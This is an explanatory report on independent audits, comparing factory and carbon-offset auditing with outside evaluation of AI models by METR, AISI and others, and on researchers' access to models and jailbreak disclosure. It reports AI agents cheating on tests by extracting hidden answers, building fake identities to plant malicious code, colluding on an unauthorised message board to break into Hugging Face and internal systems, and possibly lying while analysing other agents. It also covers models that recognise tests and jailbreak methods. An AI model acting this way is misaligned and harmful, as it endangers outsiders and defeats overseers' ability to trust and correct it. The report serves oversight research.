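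The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The Board's pattern of punishment explains this fairly well. It warned a plant of closure, or ordered its power cut off, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, while mild offenders had little reason to clean up. If the Board had never punished anyone, more accurate audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

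### What the experiment can credit

Duflo and colleagues applied random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat checks to every plant in the reformed group, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the overall effect. It does not prove that having someone other than the plant pay auditors is enough to make them honest.

The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected each to work badly alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the readings as before. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business, even when a fifth of the work is checked. An auditor assigned at random still cannot measure properly if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

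The accuracy bonus started a year after the other new rules, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell throughout the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's main evidence because the researchers did not randomly choose who received the bonus, and something else could have changed that January.

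The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Training and professional ethics cannot explain that difference, because each firm took the same staff and habits to both groups of plants.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development projects and supported this one, the Board approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, with random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that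 the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Researchers writing in 2013 said that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Britain's government soon created a partial exception by paying for the yearly audit of Huawei's inspection centre, though Huawei had a say in choosing the audit firm.

### When every party gains from a lenient audit

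Projects that prevent emissions, for instance by protecting a forest, sell carbon credits to companies that want to offset their own emissions. The project's developer picks an auditor from a registry's approved list and pays for the audit. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that auditors do not make these credits trustworthy. They write that most projects that have been closely scrutinized greatly exaggerated their benefits.

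They studied 95 auditor-approved projects at Verra, the largest voluntary registry, that had overstated their credits. According to the climate news site Drilled, 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had worked on at least one of these projects. Giles told Mongabay that this was evidence of "a structural problem" (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025).

Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked the 95 projects, out of 2,485 on its register, because they knew these had overstated credits. The objection is fair, because a sample made up entirely of failures cannot show how often auditors fail. But 95 out of 2,485, just under 4 per cent, is not the failure rate either, since nobody has examined all the other projects as closely. The 95 projects were spread across 21 auditors, which counts against the idea that a few rogue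 firms were to blame.

Gujarat's reform would be harder to copy in the carbon credit market. The Board in Gujarat wanted accurate readings because it needed them to enforce its limits, so auditors who worked on its terms had a reason to report truthfully. Giles and Coglianese point out that carbon credit sellers, buyers and registries all gain when a project claims more credits. A registry could end developers' influence over auditors by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, but the auditors would then depend on a registry that also gains from higher claims.

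## Outside testing of AI models by invited evaluators

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment from the companies it examines, unlike the auditors of factories and carbon projects. It accepts free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore depends on developers for access rather than fees, and a developer that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

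Apollo Research, another private evaluator, tests whether models deceive people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test new models, often before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use outside results to persuade governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. This pressure is milder than what Huawei faced. Some laws and codes now deal with outside evaluation, but developers have arranged many of these tests voluntarily.

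Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to AI models as ordinary customers, and only a select few had early or more extensive access.

### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what evaluators can see. With black-box access, evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access shows some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access shows all of them, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

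Access to a model's written reasoning and to versions without safeguards matters a great deal today. In Charnock and colleagues' newer scheme, both still count as black-box access.

| What evaluators get | Questions they can answer |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Can users get the model to do something dangerous? |
| Visible reasoning | Did it fail because it couldn't do the task, or because it refused or held back? Did it cheat? |
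| A version without safeguards | What could it do if the protections failed? |
| Internal documents and staff | How did the developer train, test and monitor it? Does the evidence support the developer's claims? |
| Model weights | What abilities might further training bring out? What happens inside the model? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the system's answers, because they are concrete evidence about that particular system and evaluators can easily ask again. It also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee looks weaker now that models can recognise tests, since they may behave differently outside them.

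Testers can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the questions in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read it are more likely to be able to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. This works only if the reasoning is fairly honest. A developer that penalises a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before.

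Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. A tester who sees only the protected product can't tell whether a dangerous ability is missing or merely blocked. Removing the safeguards shows which, but the public can't use that version. Evaluators therefore need both versions to assess what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

Documents and interviews let evaluators trace a problem to the training data or to a decision by the developer, and help them choose better tests. They also make evaluators more dependent on what the developer tells them.

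With the weights, evaluators can search for failures systematically instead of guessing at questions. They can also train the model a little further to check for harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. But an evaluator with the weights and no documents still wouldn't know what data the developer used or how it monitors its own staff's use of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which outsiders can run any analysis through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues found that access of this depth remained very limited, and none of the engagements described below is known to have included it.

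Evaluators can also test a model more thoroughly when they have more time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, which could let them design tests for the particular model and repeat any that gave odd results.

### METR's tests of two OpenAI models

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, METR tested the model with access to its reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the reasoning revealed many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, although the answers were OpenAI's own statements.

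METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the published report left out: some details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The interim report came six days before the launch, so OpenAI had that long to act on anything alarming.

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR more to work with for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR set out to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, with length judged by how long the task takes a skilled person.

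GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

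An evaluator who saw only the final scores would have reported the last figure, which was at least 24 times the first. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, which was the most important question, but it based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the developer, had supplied.

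METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that this review would look only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR had accepted the same kind of agreement and approval for its evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

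These terms resemble the agreement that kept Echelon silent about ArcSight, yet METR published an unflattering account of a major product. OpenAI evidently chose not to use its power to keep METR silent. Readers can't tell what it would have done if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

### Anthropic's reports on its own risks

METR has also checked a developer's argument instead of testing a model itself. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", the danger that models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own staff, and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

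Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR (2026). METR reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the revised version, and promised a further review if any other changes affected its opinion. The order of events suggests that METR's comments influenced the text, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to revise it.

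As part of the arrangement, METR also compared the public report with the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Readers still can't see the redacted passages, but they at least have an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove them.

Reviewing a document has limits, since even a well-argued report can rest on systems that don't work as described. METR partly addressed this in a separate exercise. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In May 2026, METR also published a review of the section on the risks of automating AI research in another Anthropic report (METR, 2026).

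### The UK institute and the version it wasn't shown

AISI has had some of the deepest access of any outside evaluator. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that their findings informed changes to the company's defences.

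In the summer of 2026 AISI reported a more troubling result from its tests of models' hacking skills. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of them involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent (a model that carries out a task on its own) tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's manager to accept it. The manager rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.

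Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. If every run carried that risk, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43 per cent chance of missing the behaviour.

AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which it described as common practice for finding out the most a model can do. The results therefore don't measure how often customers would see such behaviour, but they show that a test can itself endanger outsiders if the evaluator doesn't contain it properly.

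Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. In its own later simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the next version, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent.

AISI did not get to check that improvement before the release. In September Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 in advance, the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but that was also true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test. No public evidence supports the suspicion that Anthropic was avoiding another embarrassing report, and it soon emerged that the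 American government also had views on the matter.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the United States had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The explanation was "Because they're American companies". On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI had published findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it had not lost all access to American models. But the episode showed that even a government evaluator with an established relationship could lose its place in the schedule at short notice.

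### Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a series of cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Afterwards, it invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Unlike in a pre-release test, the evidence already existed, and OpenAI held all of it.

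METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

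The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The exercises had contributed to this behaviour, since many were impossible to complete honestly.

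METR got better evidence from OpenAI by pointing out gaps in what it first received. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Investigators who see only suspicious-looking records can't easily learn how the suspicious activity began or how common it was. After METR's complaint, OpenAI invited the team back and added nearly 1,200 records, some of them duplicates, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

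METR then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Researchers who used Facebook's flawed dataset had no comparable check.

The team still could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore could not rerun the exercises to see what the model would do under other conditions. The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, so METR could not answer them. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards since May and compromised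 more of its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

The agreement left out much of what METR thought most important. Just before reaching it, METR had proposed that developers keep systematic logs of such incidents and let independent researchers study the worst ones to find out what motives drove the agents and how training had produced those motives (reported by The Decoder). The investigators did study the agents' motives, but not where those motives came from.

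They also had too much to read. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144. Many of the agents' records were much longer. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied. This weakens the finding, repeated in Greenblatt's (2026) shorter account, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

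OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. METR marked the important cuts, including one about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. METR also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, which it had not done for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to be lenient towards the developer that invited it.

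The incident also changes how METR's June report reads. METR had found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving through its monitoring and shared what it found. OpenAI later said that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, the day METR published the report. METR had warned that a pre-release test couldn't establish whether models were learning to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's systems. A test of one product was also unlikely to reveal much about a different model that OpenAI used only internally.

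METR had tried a broader approach that spring. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which summarises the METR pilot of the same name, says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not protect them well against a determined effort to shut them down. That conclusion was a better guide to the events of July than the test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

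### Has a test delayed or changed a release?

No published account of these engagements documents a launch that an evaluator's findings delayed. The changes on record are smaller.

| Engagement | Access beyond answers | Change reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | Reasoning, checklist answers | None |
| METR on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic revised the report |
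| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning, version without safeguards, questionnaire | None |
| AISI on Mythos 5 | Version without cyber safeguards | Anthropic paused some outside tests and tightened containment |
| METR and Redwood on the break-in | About 1,300 agents' records, interviews with nine researchers | The findings informed OpenAI's own report |

In 2025, Anthropic said that government testers' findings had led it to change its defences, which is the clearest effect of outside testing on a product. The closest case to an altered release is Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review. Ticong doesn't say what the review found, so the restriction may have had more to do with national policy than with a test result.

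The UK government claims in a factsheet that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions", but it names no release that changed as a result. OpenAI added protections to GPT-6 Astra after concluding that the model had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. In its overview, OpenAI attributes these protections to the model's abilities, and it is unclear how much outside tests contributed.

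Some of the evaluators' influence may never become public. A developer that postpones a launch for a week because of an evaluator's private warning has little reason to announce it, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop the evaluator from doing so. The timing of the tests probably explains part of the record too. An evaluator who arrives a few days before launch can find a fault that a filter will fix, but by then the developer has finished training the model and may have promised the product to customers.

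### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to get around them, and that a leak of this knowledge would help attackers. Someone with a version that never refuses could misuse it directly. Access can also expose trade secrets, since even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another.

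Supervised access also takes up the time of skilled staff, often in the weeks before a launch when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce most of these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and one staff member who deals with the evaluators. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) has drawn up a chart that matches types of access with their risks and ways to reduce those risks.

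Secrecy and cost don't explain every restriction. OpenAI could reasonably remove technical details from METR's account of the break-in. But protecting those details doesn't seem to require an end date of 13 July for the whole investigation, since METR's researchers were already reading confidential records in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI said it chose that date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. That makes sense for a study of the attack, but the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems may have mattered just as much for safety.

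### Proposals for stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these individually negotiated arrangements with an auditing profession. They define four levels of assurance and regard the lowest as the minimum for leading developers. They count METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest audits to reach that level. They propose the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

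Several of their proposals would have changed the terms of the engagements above. Auditors would choose their own criteria and could widen an investigation as new issues emerged, so a developer could not fix seven questions in advance. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, such as after a major model update.

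Brundage and colleagues would have private organisations do most of the auditing, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards and back an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies. The dispute over AISI's access is another reason not to rely on government testers alone, since one government can ask companies to shut out another's testers.

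Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR or Apollo, which would have a larger role under this plan, so they have an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and few people know the present obstacles better.

Persuading developers to agree is harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and that insurers offer better terms for audited models. Either measure would give developers a commercial reason to accept conditions they now refuse, but could also tempt them to look for the cheapest audit that qualifies, as the plants in Gujarat did. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone still has to work out how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

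## Access to AI models through interfaces, limited releases and open weights

Developers invite evaluators at METR and AISI to test their models, but most researchers who study AI models work without an invitation. Depending on what the developer allows, they can pay to use a model through a chat window or an API, apply for a place in a limited release, or download the weights.

### Limited releases from GPT-2 to LLaMA

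In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing English, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the caution reasonable, because OpenAI did not yet know what it had built.

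During the delay, OpenAI shared unreleased versions with a few university groups. A group at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for several ideologies. The delay gave some outsiders time to study the risks, but it could not keep the technology scarce for long. Two young computer scientists published their own full-size version that August.

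Under structured access, which Shevlane proposed in 2022, the restriction can be permanent, since users reach the model only through the developer's servers.

Meta chose a limited release for LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get the files back. A leak was always likely. For example, if 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99 per cent.

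### What paying customers can find out

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers can establish using closed models and using open weights.

| Research goal | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Possible | Possible |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed and available | Possible |
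| Compare two models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Possible |
| Infer from behaviour why a model acts as it does | Only if the developer also supplies information it now withholds | Possible |
| Study a model's inner workings | Impossible | Sometimes, but may require the training data or code |

A researcher who gets a chatbot to do something dangerous has shown that it can happen, even if the developer changes the model the next day. But the researcher needs a model that stays the same to measure how often it happens or to tell whether a later version is safer.

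Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a test that asked models whether numbers were prime. Results changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two Princeton researchers then pointed out that an early version of the test contained only prime numbers. A model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none, although neither could tell primes from other numbers. The test therefore showed a change in the models' behaviour but could not show that they had lost an ability.

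Customers also test a whole product, not just a model. Developers may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a refusal or a correct sum may come from one of these additions rather than from the model.

Some information never reaches the customer. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, and the usual ways to measure this rely on the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A fully closed product provides only text, without those probabilities. The doctor can ask the model how confident it is, but its reply may not match them.

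Once a developer retires a model, nobody can exactly repeat even a careful study that used it, though the study's results may still be right. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 uses of named models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42 per cent of cases, the developer had already retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The count leaves out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", without a version.

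Researchers can lose access even to a model with open weights if they rely on someone else to run it and keep no copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that tested fifteen models in late May and early June 2026. By 17 August, the provider running them had withdrawn ten, including models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, Chinese companies that publish many of their models' weights.

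Researchers are also responsible for some failures to reproduce results. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five, mostly because the original researchers had left out code or data, and could not fully reproduce the results of any. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that researchers' code had become easier to run since 2023, but problems with access and unidentified model versions had grown as more researchers used commercial interfaces.

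Customers can still find serious flaws. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers confirmed the copying by searching for the passages in their own huge collection of web pages. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing, and ChatGPT later began warning users that such requests might break its terms.

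### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

A developer can also give some users a worse model without telling them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed in the card that Fable's answers to requests about building the most advanced AI models would be deliberately weakened, and that users would not see this.

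Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but the affected requests might be nearly all that people who study AI development send. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the limit would prevent academics from measuring the model's abilities. Anthropic seems to have been worried mainly about rivals who would use Fable to build competing models. Keeping the limit secret would have helped against them, since a visible refusal shows a rival which requests to reword.

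The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible by having Fable openly pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Public criticism had changed a major product in less than two days. But the critics knew about the limit only because Anthropic had documented it. Slightly disappointing test scores alone would have given them little reason to suspect it.

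### Permission to test and to publish

Developers' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. That is sensible for ordinary users, but researchers can't test a safeguard without trying to defeat it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied other people's work.

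Longpre and colleagues drew on their own experience and that of their colleagues, and withheld most details to protect researchers' anonymity, so their account doesn't show how common suspensions were. They also couldn't count people who had decided not to start research. They described researchers who chose milder subjects, or showed their results only to friends, because they didn't know what a developer would tolerate.

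They asked developers for two commitments:

- **Legal protection.** The developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Otherwise it could use American laws on computer access and copyright against them.
- **Protection of accounts.** The developer tries not to suspend such researchers, and offers an appeal if it does. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, so that the developer would not pick its own critics.

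One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on how people behave, not who they say they are, so anyone who broke the law or published a dangerous method too early would lose it. This answer works better for lawsuits than for suspensions. A court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but a developer can't undo the harm if it leaves an account open while the owner collects instructions for a weapon. Requiring a university's approval in advance would reduce that danger, but it would exclude people without the right connections. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised the same concern, that special access for academics could entrench existing inequalities between research groups.

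OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published standard terms that any developer can adopt.

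Many of the same researchers then turned to what happens after somebody finds a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors. Some of them had found the flaw in ChatGPT, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Because a trick that works on one model often works on others, the proposal calls for a standard report form and a central office that would pass each report to every company affected.

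Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released a working version of the flaw-reporting form in July 2026 and describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that reporting one flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With their tool, a researcher can prepare a single report by filling in as few as six fields. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

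In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies whose policies did address AI flaws usually accepted reports about stolen models but rarely about jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The largest developers differ considerably in how they treat jailbreaks. The table shows their approaches as of August 2026 and is based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

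| Developer and subject | How outsiders can report a jailbreak | Can they publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone may report, without pay or a non-disclosure agreement | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with OpenAI's consent |
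| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No agreement covers this |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No agreement covers this |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a report to SpaceXAI's address describing a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. The report included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, has found that developers dispute how serious a flaw is and don't guarantee to act on it, even when the person reporting it has good contacts there.

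Days after Fable 5 was released, the US government suspended access to it, reportedly because of a jailbreak. Anthropic set up its open channel for hacking after the suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why Anthropic's rules for hacking are much freer than its rules for biological weapons. The timing supports their explanation, but Anthropic may have had another reason. Instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. That can justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it hardly justifies a ban on mentioning that a jailbreak existed and that the developer has fixed it.

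### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's response

Customers often can't read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of that reasoning. It cited competitive advantage as one reason, since rivals could have used the full text to train their own models.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with abilities close to o1's. Anyone could read its full reasoning and download its weights for free. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped the US chart of free iPhone apps, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

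In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would soon show a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 for the change of mind. OpenAI began showing fuller summaries for its o3-mini model on 6 February. Users had been asking for more detail since o1 came out, but given the timing and Altman's explanation, R1 probably caused the change, or at least brought it forward.

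The change in how OpenAI displayed its models' reasoning did little for scrutiny, because the company still simplified the reasoning and removed unsafe content before showing it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model planned to cheat needs the original text, since the processed version may leave out the sentence that reveals the plan.

In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that not all his colleagues agreed and open models were not the top priority. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model at the end of March and on 5 August released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

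R1's part in that decision is harder to establish, because more than six months had passed since its release and any of several other factors could have persuaded OpenAI without it. Meta had been publishing weights for two years, some businesses wanted models they could run on their own computers, and the American government had begun to encourage open models.

The gpt-oss models gave outsiders much more to examine than the longer summaries had. Users could read the full reasoning, and OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found flaws in the smaller model. But two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, with its weights closed and its full reasoning hidden. Competition had led OpenAI to open only a weaker model, from which researchers could draw only indirect conclusions about the model most customers used.

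### What researchers do with open weights

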